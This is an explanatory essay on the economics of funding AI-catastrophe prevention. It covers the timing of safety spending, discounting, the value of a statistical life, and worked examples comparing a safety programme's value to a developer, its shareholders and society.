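A catastrophe that destroyed financial markets would also destroy the fund, just when survivors needed it. If humanity went extinct, the fund would have no owners. A higher market return would not help, because it would only make people richer in futures without the catastrophe, and they could not use that wealth to compensate those who died in the other futures.

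### When waiting a year pays

Market returns remain useful to someone who has already set money aside for safety and is deciding when to spend it. If the funder waits a year, the budget grows by the return, r. But there is a probability, h, that the catastrophe or the last chance to prevent it comes first. The cost of each unit of risk reduction may also rise, at a rate c. The value of waiting, relative to spending now, is

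(1 + r) × (1 − h) ÷ (1 + c).

Waiting pays if this is above 1, which is roughly when r is greater than h + c.

Suppose spending $50 million today would lower the probability of a catastrophe by one percentage point. With r at 7 percent, h at 5 percent and c at 10 percent, the budget grows to $53.5 million in a year, but a one-point reduction then costs $55 million. The budget can then buy a reduction of 0.97 points, which has a 95 percent chance of coming before the catastrophe, so the expected reduction is 0.92 points. Waiting a year loses nearly 8 percent of the budget's expected effect, and waiting five years loses about a third.

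Other values reverse the answer.

| Return (r) | Chance of being too late (h) | Yearly change in cost (c) | Effect of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5% | +10% | −8% |
| 7% | 1% | +2% | +4% |
| 7% | 5% | −10% | +13% |
| 7% | 20% | −10% | −5% |
| 40% | 5% | +10% | +21% |

The last chance to prevent a catastrophe may come long before the catastrophe itself. If a company releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, for example, it cannot take the model back, even if years pass before anyone misuses it. The value of h should include such events.

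The cost of reducing risk could rise if funders use up the cheapest opportunities first or compete for the same few researchers. It could fall if researchers learn more from studying advanced models, or if AI can do some of their work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argues that some kinds of work are worth more early and others later. A funder might therefore train researchers now but wait to test safeguards for a type of model that does not exist yet.

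The condition does not include the discount rate for the averted loss, because the money reduces the same risk whether the funder spends it this year or next. So board members who disagree about how to discount a catastrophe can still agree on when to spend a given budget.

A funder can also divide the budget between the two years, which is often best because the first million dollars usually achieves more than the fiftieth million. Suppose the effect of each year's spending is proportional to its square root. With r, h and c at 7, 5 and 10 percent, the best plan is to spend 53 percent of the budget now and the rest next year. This achieves 37 percent more than spending everything now, even though saving the whole budget for next year would achieve less than spending it all now.

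### Patient philanthropy and AI timelines

Philanthropists have long debated whether to give now or later. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, studies a donor who is more patient than the other funders of the same cause. This donor has to consider that the others may give less if the donor gives early. A donor who values future people as much as present people and earns a positive return may do best to invest for a long time. The 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to do far more good* also covers the risks of waiting. Humanity might destroy itself before the donor spends the money, or people might become so rich that the money could do little for them.

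In *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, Michael Dickens estimates a discount rate from such risks, including extinction, seizure of the money, its managers abandoning the donor's values, and changes in opportunities to do good. Dickens treats an extinction risk of 0.2 percent a year as moderately high and suggests that long-lived institutions might fail at about 0.5 percent a year. If h is the sum of the two, 0.7 percent, and r is 7 percent, waiting is better unless costs rise by more than about 6 percent a year. A commenter on the paper objects that 0.5 percent is too low, because many institutions have survived for centuries only by changing what they stand for.

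Short AI timelines make h much larger. Suppose general AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and its arrival ends any chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the risk is the same each year, it is 6.7 percent a year. At a 7 percent return, waiting is slightly worse than spending now, even if the cost of safety work never rises.

Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, models this choice for all AI safety donors together. The donors do not know when general AI will arrive or how much research will be enough to make it safe. In the model, everyone dies if they have not funded enough research by the time it arrives. If they have, they can spend whatever money remains on other good things.

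| Median time until general AI | Best spending, as a share of capital |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 30 years | At most 3% a year |
| 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

In the model, optimal spending is faster when timelines are shorter, but even with a ten-year timeline, more than half the original capital remains unspent after a decade. This is partly because of the value the model assigns to leftover money. A commenter argued that money hardly matters once humanity has survived, so donors should only maximise the chance of survival. An earlier version of the model did that, and its optimal plan was to spend a much larger share each decade, sometimes all the remaining money at once. Both versions assume that donors can turn any amount of money into research immediately.

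Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, conclude that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 percent, when they were spending at most 3 percent. They find that the best schedule in most cases achieves 5 to 15 percent more than spending only the interest. Their model allows for a "fire alarm", a clear warning after which funders spend everything they have left. Cook later acknowledged that Trammell had found a subtle problem in how the model handles the period after the alarm, but had not recalculated the results at that point.

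Cook's support for faster spending depends mainly on how soon general AI is likely to arrive. If it were unlikely to arrive this century, Cook would almost certainly favour spending less (*Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience*).

Donors can also give now and still have the money invested. Bouchard (2025) points out in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* that the recipients of a gift could invest it themselves. A safety organisation with its own endowment could save most of it, but spend quickly if a danger appeared. However, the donor could no longer choose a better organisation later.

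### Saving for an intelligence explosion

Very high investment returns could make waiting worthwhile even if general AI is close. In Forethought's podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, researchers William MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that donors who take advanced AI seriously could plausibly multiply their money by 10 to 100. They argue that donors should spend most of it during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, because the arrival of general AI is not a hard deadline for spending.

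If a donor's money grows tenfold but has a 50 percent chance of arriving too late, waiting buys more risk reduction in expectation as long as risk reduction becomes less than five times as expensive. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that it will become far more expensive than that. MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor might give 5 percent of the current budget before the end of 2029, and Manifund recommends 30 to 50 percent.

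Manifund expects enormous donations from people who already own stock in AI companies. In its example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. After a tenfold return, the donor would have $10 billion, but other donors' stock would have risen too, and total funding would be about $1 trillion a year. The donor could then provide only 1 percent of it. If a donor's influence depends on the fraction of funding they provide, the same influence would cost 500 times as much.

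This is probably too pessimistic about money spent later. A dollar can still pay for a useful experiment when other people have more dollars, and not all the new money will go to safety. The forecast of later abundance may also be wrong for some projects. *We need unhobbled donors* predicts that the new money will arrive slowly and unevenly, and urges smaller donors to fund neglected projects that the largest funders won't start.

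The two sides partly agree about what to fund now. MacAskill thinks the best spending will often be the kind that lets donors give more effectively during the intelligence explosion. Manifund argues that much ordinary giving already does this, because new organisations need years to learn what works and earn people's trust. Such grants lower the cost of reducing risk later, a cost that the simple condition treats as beyond the funder's control.

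They also differ in what they want the money to achieve. A commenter on Manifund's post explains that MacAskill thinks the future could be much better or worse even if humanity survives. Money that arrives after the greatest danger of extinction has passed could still improve that future, so h is lower for MacAskill than for a donor who only wants to prevent extinction.

### Borrowing to fund safety

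If a funder loses by waiting, it might gain by spending next year's money this year. Chow and colleagues argue that people who expect advanced AI sooner than market prices imply should consider borrowing to fund work such as AI safety. They call this impatient philanthropy. In their example, someone believes humanity has a 50 percent chance of going extinct next year and can borrow $10 at zero interest. Their expected repayment is only $5, and borrowing remains attractive to them at any interest rate below 100 percent.

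The same reasoning works with smaller risks. Suppose a funder puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent a year and borrows $100 million for ten years at 2 percent after inflation. The debt grows to $122 million, but the funder sees only a 60 percent chance that anyone will be alive to repay it, so the expected repayment is $73 million. If safety work is also becoming more expensive, the gain from borrowing to spend now is larger.

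Chow and colleagues also suggest betting that interest rates will rise. That bet pays only if investors change their minds before a catastrophe, whereas borrowing to spend now does not depend on what investors later believe.

Few safety organisations could borrow at 2 percent. An organisation with little income or collateral might have to pay 9 percent after inflation, and its expected repayment would then be $142 million. The argument is stronger for a government, which can borrow cheaply, than for a charity.

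The argument also depends on the debt vanishing in a catastrophe. If people survive, the funder will have to repay lenders out of a reduced income or default when the lenders badly need the money. If advanced AI arrives later than the funder expected, the repayments will use up money that could have paid for safety work nearer the time of danger.

Chow and colleagues lean towards trusting the market's forecast. They ask philanthropists to allow for any difference between their own discount rate and the rate at which they can borrow, but not to rethink all their calculations.

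### Mission hedging

A funder who is unsure how fast AI will advance can invest in assets that rise in value when safety work is most needed. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has argued that a foundation may do better by owning shares in companies whose activities it opposes, because it then has more money when those activities do more harm. For AI safety, this strategy, called mission hedging, would mean owning shares in AI companies.

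Suppose fast and slow AI are equally likely. A foundation can put $100 million into a broad fund that will be worth $107 million in either case, or into AI shares that will be worth $171 million if AI is fast and $43 million if it is slow. Both have the same average return. The table shows the effect of the money in units of what $1 million would achieve if AI were slow.

| Effect of a dollar if AI is fast | Broad fund | AI shares |
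|---|---|---|
| Four times as large as if AI is slow | 268 | 364 |
| Half as large as if AI is slow | 80 | 64 |

If a dollar achieves four times as much when AI is fast, the shares are 36 percent more useful than the fund. They would still be the better choice if they paid a quarter less in both futures. This margin matters because the shares may already be expensive, as in Chen's model, where households buy them to protect their incomes.

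But a greater danger does not guarantee that each dollar will achieve more. As Manifund points out, if other donors also own AI shares, fast progress will make them all rich at once, and they may run out of good projects to fund. In the example, if a dollar achieves half as much when AI progress is fast, the shares are 20 percent less useful than the fund.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, objects that investing in AI could also accelerate the problem. This concern is greater when a foundation gives a developer new capital than when it buys existing shares from another investor, although heavy demand for existing shares can make it cheaper for the company to raise money. Owning shares also creates a conflict of interest, because the foundation could lose money by supporting strict safety rules.

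Mission hedging fails if the catastrophe happens before the foundation sells its shares. A foundation that waits for the highest price may hold them until it is too late to fund prevention. It could reduce this risk by committing in advance to sell a fixed proportion whenever the shares double and to spend the proceeds on safety within a year.

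## Averted deaths and the chance of survival

A funder who has decided when to spend still needs to know how much a lower risk is worth. In many AI catastrophes, the largest loss would be deaths, which have no market price. Economists instead use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying.

### How economists value a lower risk of death

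Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some danger, and each would pay $1,180 to remove it. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation used this as its main figure for 2021, with an uncertainty range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

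Some economists ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death. Others look at what people spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets, or how much more they earn in dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. Both methods have weaknesses, since survey respondents do not have to pay the amounts they state and workers may misjudge the risks of their jobs.

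The value of a life is part of the payoff and should be counted before discounting. If each life is valued at $10 million, 1,000 deaths are a loss of $10 billion, the same size as the loss that the board's programme makes less likely.

People will probably pay more for safety as they get richer, so the value of saving a life should also grow over time. Freeman and Groom suggest a default growth rate of about 2 percent a year for health benefits, with the standard discount rate applied afterwards. If saving a life now is worth $10 million, saving one in ten years is worth $9.1 million today at a 3 percent discount rate. Without the growth, the figure would be $7.4 million.

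The beta of preventing extinction also depends on how fast the value of a life rises with income. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari cites estimates that the value of a life rises by 0.5 to 1 percent when income rises by 1 percent. This suggests a beta between 0.5 and 1, well below the 2.1 implied by Jones's earlier model of growth and extinction.

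### A risk that everyone shares

The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Most people could not pay that much at once, and each additional dollar they gave up would hurt more than the last.

Using this value for extinction also assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as losing each person separately. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that people may consider extinction worse, because it also ends everything they hoped would outlast them. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suggest an evolutionary reason for treating the two differently: people who die can leave children behind, but a species that dies out cannot.

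Chevalier adds that people who pay for ordinary safety, such as a car with airbags, mostly protect themselves, whereas a country that prevents human extinction also protects everyone else. American spending on American lives is therefore weak evidence of what the country would pay to save the whole world.

### Jones's estimate of what to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. In the model, people spend the same share every year for ten years. Humanity then either goes extinct or survives, with a probability that depends on the spending:

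extinction risk = unavoidable risk + avoidable risk × e^(−effectiveness × spending).

In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent without any spending, and half of it is avoidable. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Jones values a life at $10 million today and at about $7.5 million at the end of the decade, when today's typical 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

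The discount rate has a modest effect on the spending Jones recommends, and several other assumptions matter at least as much. Jones multiplies the value of survival by 0.99 for every year of waiting, which is equivalent to a discount rate of about 1 percent. Using 7 percent instead would lower the recommended spending from 15.8 to 9.6 percent of GDP a year.

| Assumption changed | Recommended spending, share of GDP a year |
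|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2 percent | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. Spending at least 1 percent a year was justified in 65 percent of the simulations, and spending nothing was best in 33 percent.

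Jones compares these results with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. The comparison makes large spending on safety seem less strange, but he acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that 4 percent may not have been the right amount.

### An error in the cost of ten years' spending

The baseline recommendation, to spend 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years, fails a simple cost-benefit check. It costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk of extinction from 1 to 0.67 percent. At $7.5 million a life, that reduction is worth about $25,000 per person, less than a fifth of the cost.

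The mistake in the March 2025 working paper is in its units. The equation measures the value of life in units of one year's consumption, but counts the sacrifice from ten years of spending as if it lasted only one year. Correcting this has the same effect on recommended spending as dividing the risk by ten. At a risk of 1 percent, recommended spending in the corrected baseline is zero, and by a rough calculation only about 15 percent of the simulations would justify any. The abstract of Jones's later published chapter still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most cases.

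That conclusion can still hold after the correction if the risk is higher. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, recommended spending in the corrected model is 8.3 percent of GDP a year at a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But the questions were not limited to the next decade, and Lashkari warns that their wording may have influenced the answers.

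The conclusion can also hold if safety work is more effective. If a tenth of a year's GDP could remove half of the avoidable risk, recommended spending under the corrected model would be about 2 percent of GDP a year, even at a 1 percent risk.

A government can calculate a break-even point instead of using the model. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. With Jones's discounting, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.13 percentage points. At a 7 percent discount rate, it has to lower the risk by at least 0.22 points.

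### What governments spend on asteroid defence

The United States spends far less on defence against asteroids, another extinction risk, than the value of a statistical life would suggest. Chevalier estimates that an asteroid has a 2.4-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the country or a substantial part of it. In 2022 NASA's DART mission deliberately struck a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier guesses that American asteroid defence has halved the danger for about $3 billion. Over ten years, that saves about 4,080 American lives in expectation, at a cost of roughly $0.75 million each, which is a tenth of the value Jones places on a life.

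A government that buys safety at $0.75 million per life values lives at least that highly but might have been willing to pay much more, so this comparison does not show that Americans value their lives at only $0.75 million. Chevalier therefore has to assume that more money would have kept reducing the danger at the same cost. Stopping at $3 billion could be reasonable if the next telescope or spacecraft would achieve much less than the earlier ones.

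Voters do not seem to oppose the spending. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not defend against asteroids. Voters may find it hard to judge the right budget for such a small probability, and this would be harder still for AI, where experts disagree about the probability. Governments may also hope other countries will pay. Chevalier worries that if the United States restricted AI development for safety, some other countries might even take more risks to get ahead.

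Lashkari compares the proposed spending with climate policy, on which the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP. The dangers of climate change and the ways to reduce them are better understood than those of AI. Lashkari also asks whether safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI. If the most effective safety measure is to delay a model, the main loss is the benefit of using the model during the delay, which a research budget would not include.

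### A programme that passes at a 7 percent discount rate

Shulman and Thornley assess a particular set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, rather than trying to find the ideal budget. They estimate that ten years of these measures would cost the United States less than $400 billion and lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

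An American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The measures therefore save, in expectation, at least 181,500 of the 330 million people in the United States. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, saving that many lives is worth $1.27 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays all the costs immediately and gets the whole benefit after ten years. Even at a discount rate of 7 percent, the benefit is worth $646 billion, well above the cost. The benefit would exceed the cost at any rate up to about 12 percent. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the result does not depend on future generations.

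Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the risk reduction is a judgement. They ask readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit the current evidence, and argue that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. At a 7 percent discount rate, the measures break even if they reduce the risk by 0.062 percentage points. The result therefore still holds if the true effect is a third smaller than they assume, but not if it is half as large.

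Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which would pay for itself at a 7 percent discount rate if it lowered the probability of a global catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points. A sceptic would have to think that this spending would prevent fewer than one catastrophe in 65,000 possible futures.

The government could justify still more spending if other countries shared the cost. On these conservative assumptions, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but it could be worthwhile for a group of countries that counted the benefits to all their citizens.

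### How much extinction risk to accept for faster growth

Growiec and Prettner consider a government that can prevent AI from taking over economic decisions, but only by giving up faster growth. For discount rates from 0.2 to 5 percent, they calculate the largest risk of extinction that would be worth taking to raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. The last column gives the earliest extinction date at which the faster growth would still be worth it, assuming that extinction is certain but comes later.

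| Discount rate | Acceptable immediate risk, γ = 1 | Acceptable immediate risk, γ = 1.5 | Earliest acceptable extinction, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 3,567 years |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 613 years |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 118 years |

Raising the discount rate makes distant extinction easier to accept. With γ at 1, it also makes immediate risk harder to accept, because an impatient society gains less from many years of rapid growth. At the 3 percent discount rate in Growiec and Prettner's main example, raising γ from 1 to 1.5 reduces the acceptable risk from 45 to 0.28 percent. Their text misprints the lower figure as 0.0028 percent.

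The very small risks in the γ = 1.5 column depend on an extremely high value of life. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive, which makes a year of life worth about 430 years of today's consumption when γ is 1.5, compared with six in Jones's earlier model. This difference in the value of life explains most of the disagreement between the two models. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk for growth of 10 percent is 4.9 percent in Jones's model and less than a thousandth of a percent in Growiec and Prettner's.

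Growiec and Prettner advise caution because economists have little experience applying ordinary risk aversion to extinction. Their results are also weak evidence for any particular limit on acceptable risk, unless one accepts the value of life they use.

### Several catastrophes at once

The value of preventing one catastrophe also depends on the risk of others. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each have a 50 percent chance of ending humanity this century, independently of each other. Removing the danger from AI raises the chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent. If someone has already removed the danger from pandemics, it raises the chance from 50 to 100 percent, a gain twice as large. If each danger had a probability of 1 percent, the gain would be about one percentage point in either case.

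The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a society should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even if each prevention programme passes a cost-benefit test by itself, because the programmes' costs also interact. For example, people might be willing to give up 45 percent of their consumption to remove any one of three dangers. If each programme costs 40 percent of consumption, they cannot afford all three. A government considering several large programmes therefore has to compare combinations of them. For small programmes such as the board's, testing each one separately is accurate enough.

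### The hazard rate in official discount rates

Some governments and economists include the chance of catastrophe in the discount rate. The *Stern Review* used 0.1 percent a year for the chance of human extinction, which implies a 9.5 percent chance of extinction within a century.

The British allowance for catastrophic risk was ten times as large, at 1 percent a year. If it had covered only extinction, it would have implied a 63 percent chance of extinction within a century. Freeman and Groom explain that it combined the risks of extinction, individual death and project obsolescence in unspecified proportions. They recommended keeping the number but using it to represent the tendency of public projects to yield larger benefits in good times. They would account for obsolescence in a project's expected benefits and leave individual mortality out of the rate.

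The October 2026 revision of HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the official guide to assessing public spending, introduced a new approach to discounting, with the headline rate of 3 percent that Freeman and Groom recommended. According to the University of York, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

### Discounting for a risk that the project reduces

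Before the change, the UK government explained that a high allowance for catastrophic risk means society should consume more in the near term. This makes sense for a railway, but that risk is the reason to fund a safety programme.

Suppose each year that humanity survives is worth 1 unit, and the hazard rate is 0.2 percent. If people are not impatient, the whole future is worth 1 ÷ 0.002 = 500 units. With impatience at 2 percent a year, it is worth 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.002), or about 45.5 units. The table shows what happens if a programme halves the hazard rate.

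| Impatience | No programme | Hazard halved for ten years | Hazard halved forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 505 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 45.5 | 45.9 | 47.6 |

Permanently halving the hazard doubles the value of the future if people are not impatient, but adds only about 5 percent if they discount the future by 2 percent a year out of impatience. Most of the extra years of survival come centuries from now, so even slight impatience makes them nearly worthless today.

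An analyst who discounts at 2.2 percent both with and without the programme would find no benefit. The programme adds nothing to the years in which humanity would have survived anyway, and the fixed discount rate leaves out the improved chance of reaching them. The correct method is to calculate the probability of survival separately with and without the programme. Dangers that the programme does not affect can stay in the discount rate.

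Most safety work lowers the risk for a limited time, as in the third column. A temporary reduction adds 1.0 percent to the value of the future without impatience and 0.9 percent with it. These percentages are similar because the programme mainly affects whether humanity gets through the next ten years. But the gain is about 5.0 units without impatience and 0.4 units with it, so impatience still matters a great deal when an analyst compares the benefit with a cost paid today.

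*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that acknowledging the risk of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it. Whether it does depends on what a programme can achieve. With impatience at 2 percent, permanently lowering the hazard rate by 0.1 percentage points adds 2.2 units if the rate starts at 0.2 percent, but only 0.2 units if it starts at 5 percent, since humanity would probably not survive long either way. Halving a 5 percent hazard rate, however, adds 7.9 units. Greater danger therefore weakens the case for a programme that removes a small, fixed amount of risk, but can strengthen the case for one that removes a large proportion of it.

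### Whether to discount for impatience

The choice between the two rows of the table is largely ethical. At 2 percent impatience, one life today counts as much as seven lives a century from now, or 20,000 lives five centuries from now, even if everyone is equally well off. CETEx, a research centre that responded to the British review, recommends setting impatience to zero because favouring present generations is hard to justify morally. The *Stern Review* took a similar view of policies that impose large, irreversible losses on future people.

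On the other side, a government is supposed to act on its citizens' preferences, and most people want good things sooner. Health economist Matthew Taylor makes this point in York Health Economics Consortium's November 2026 discussion, *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. Freeman and Groom based their 0.5 percent for impatience on the available evidence and expert opinion, though they found few good estimates of society's preferences.

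A person's impatience about their own life is weak evidence about how to treat someone else's. Someone can want a holiday this year rather than next year without believing that people born later matter less. People also aren't always impatient about their own lives. Taylor's colleague Hayden Holmes notes in the same discussion that many people would accept slightly worse health today to be healthier when they are older.

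There is also a democratic argument against giving the distant future full weight. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government that treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject such a policy, so Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which already supports much more spending on prevention. Their argument is a reason for governments to limit what they ask of the living, but it does not show that future lives are worth less.

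Freeman and Groom would keep one official rate but have analysts also report the undiscounted benefits for each period, so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately. Lowering the rate of impatience from 0.5 percent to zero raises the value of deaths prevented ten years from now by only 5 percent, but multiplies the value of deaths prevented in 300 years by about four and a half.

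## One safety programme valued for a company, its shareholders and society

The same safety programme can be a bad investment for the company that pays for it and a good one for everybody else. The invented programme below shows how much of that difference comes from the discount rate. All its inputs are illustrative:

- The programme costs $50 billion today.
- It lowers the probability of a catastrophe in year ten from 2.0 to 1.9 percent.
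- The catastrophe would destroy $60 trillion, half a year's world consumption.
- The company considering the programme is worth $1 trillion, and the catastrophe would ruin it.

Amounts are in today's prices and rates are after inflation. The safe rate is 1 percent, as in the halving example. A software company would use a rate close to 9 percent, because a WACC of about 11 percent in late 2026 is roughly 8.5 percent after inflation.

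### What the company would gain

If the company counts only its own ruin, its expected benefit in year ten is 0.1 percent of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. This benefit is worth $0.4 billion today at 9 percent and $0.9 billion at 1 percent. Even with no discounting, it is a fiftieth of the cost. The programme would break even only at a discount rate of about −32 percent a year.

A more valuable company would face the same problem. The AI developer Anthropic first offered its shares in November 2026 at prices that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*), and it was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Doubling the value of the company in the example would double its benefit to $0.8 billion at 9 percent. The company would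 have to be worth about $55 trillion to break even at 1 percent.

A greater danger would not change the company's decision either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. If the catastrophe in the example had a probability of 10 percent and the programme still removed a twentieth of that risk, the company's benefit would rise fivefold, to $2.1 billion, at a 9 percent discount rate, and the benefit to society would be $127 billion.

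The company's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out $59 trillion of the $60 trillion loss.

### Limited liability and the judgment-proof problem

Shareholders in a company with limited liability can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If the company can't pay for the harm it causes, its victims have no claim on the shareholders' homes or savings. This rule lets people diversify by owning small stakes in hundreds of companies without investigating each one. It also means that a company worth $1 trillion can pay at most a sixtieth of a $60 trillion loss, even if a court holds it fully responsible.

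The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Under strict liability, where companies pay for harm however careful they were, such a company takes too little care because it ignores any harm that exceeds its assets. At a 9 percent discount rate, a company that could pay for the whole catastrophe would value the programme at $25 billion instead of $0.4 billion.

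A negligence rule, under which only careless companies pay, can give a judgment-proof company a stronger incentive. Suppose courts regard the programme as reasonable care, and the company would survive the catastrophe unless it had to pay damages. Funding the programme would then free it from liability, removing a 2 percent chance of losing $1 trillion instead of lowering that chance by 0.1 percentage points. This is worth $8.4 billion at a 9 percent discount rate and $18 billion at 1 percent. The incentive is twenty times as strong as before, but still too weak to justify spending $50 billion.

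Judgment-proof companies also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover harm they could not have paid for. Governments can make insurance compulsory, and insurers can then charge careless companies more. This works only up to the amount insurers can pay, which Anthropic warns may be too little for an AI catastrophe.

### Shareholders who own the whole market

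Many people own a small part of almost every listed company through index funds. According to *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026), such funds, including those in American workplace pensions, could soon hold Anthropic's shares. In a catastrophe, these investors would lose much more than the value of their shares in the developer that caused it.

If the catastrophe would reduce the value of all listed companies by $30 trillion, the programme is worth $13 billion to their shareholders as a group at a 9 percent discount rate and $27 billion at 1 percent. Both values are about thirty times the programme's value to the developer, but less than its $50 billion cost. If the programme cost $10 billion, the shareholders as a group would gain at either rate, while the developer would still lose.

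Competition also matters less to investors who own the whole market. If safety work delays a product and customers buy from a rival instead, an investor with shares in both companies loses much less than one with shares only in the developer, because the rival's profits rise.

Even so, they may not act together. Suppose a fund manager holds a tenth of every company on behalf of clients and charges them 0.05 percent a year. If the developer adopted the $10 billion version of the programme, the clients would gain about $1.7 billion at the 1 percent rate, but the manager's fees would rise by less than $1 million a year. That is little money to pay for studying the programme, persuading other investors and pressing the company to act. The other investors would receive nine-tenths of the benefit without doing any of the work.

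Shareholders also disagree with one another. A founder or employee whose wealth is mostly in the developer's shares would bear much of the cost and gain little from protecting other companies. Competition law may make it risky for investors to ask rival developers to slow down together.

Even if all shareholders agreed, they would have no financial reason to count losses that fall on other people. Someone who lives on wages and owns no shares could lose half their income in the catastrophe without affecting the shareholders' calculation.

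### What society would gain

The expected loss to society falls by 0.1 percent of $60 trillion, or $60 billion. The table compares the present value of this benefit with its value to the company and to shareholders.

| Who counts the benefit | Loss they count | Value at 9% | Value at 7% | Value at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $1 trillion | $0.4 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
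| Owners of all listed companies | $30 trillion | $13 billion | $15 billion | $27 billion |
| Society | $60 trillion | $25 billion | $31 billion | $54 billion |

For society, whether the programme is worth $50 billion depends on the discount rate. It is worth that much at 1 percent but not at 7 percent, the starting rate for American public spending. The break-even rate is about 1.8 percent, so the programme would fall just short at the safe rate of 2 percent that Freeman and Groom chose for Britain.

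These figures treat a dollar lost in the catastrophe as no more valuable than any other dollar. The risk multiplier of 2.6 corrects for how poor people would be if consumption halved. If we apply it before rounding and then discount at 1 percent, the value to society rises to $143 billion. The programme would then pass at any discount rate up to about 12 percent.

People would value the averted loss more than $50 billion invested in shares, even though at 7 percent the shares would grow to $98 billion in ten years, well above the expected $60 billion. The shares could fall, and investors could exchange the same $50 billion for a guaranteed $55 billion in year ten at a safe rate of 1 percent. The risky $98 billion is therefore worth a guaranteed $55 billion to them. With the multiplier, people would value the averted loss as much as a guaranteed $158 billion.

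The multiplier is less certain than this comparison suggests. If only fast AI is dangerous, the multiplier could be about 0.5, as it was for a milder catastrophe in an earlier example. At a rate of 1 percent, the programme would then be worth $27 billion and would fail. It needs a multiplier of at least 0.92 to pass at that rate.

### If the catastrophe is extinction

Now suppose the programme lowers the probability of human extinction by the same 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, it saves 340,000 of the 340 million Americans. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the benefit in year ten is $3.4 trillion. That is worth $1.4 trillion today at a 9 percent discount rate and $3.1 trillion at 1 percent. Both figures exclude people outside the United States and future generations.

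The programme's benefits would exceed its costs at any discount rate below about 52 percent. At 9 percent, it would break even if it lowered the risk by only 0.0035 percentage points, or about one chance in 29,000. A government that agreed with these inputs could fund the programme without settling the debate about discount rates, but it would still have to decide whether the programme reduces the risk at all.

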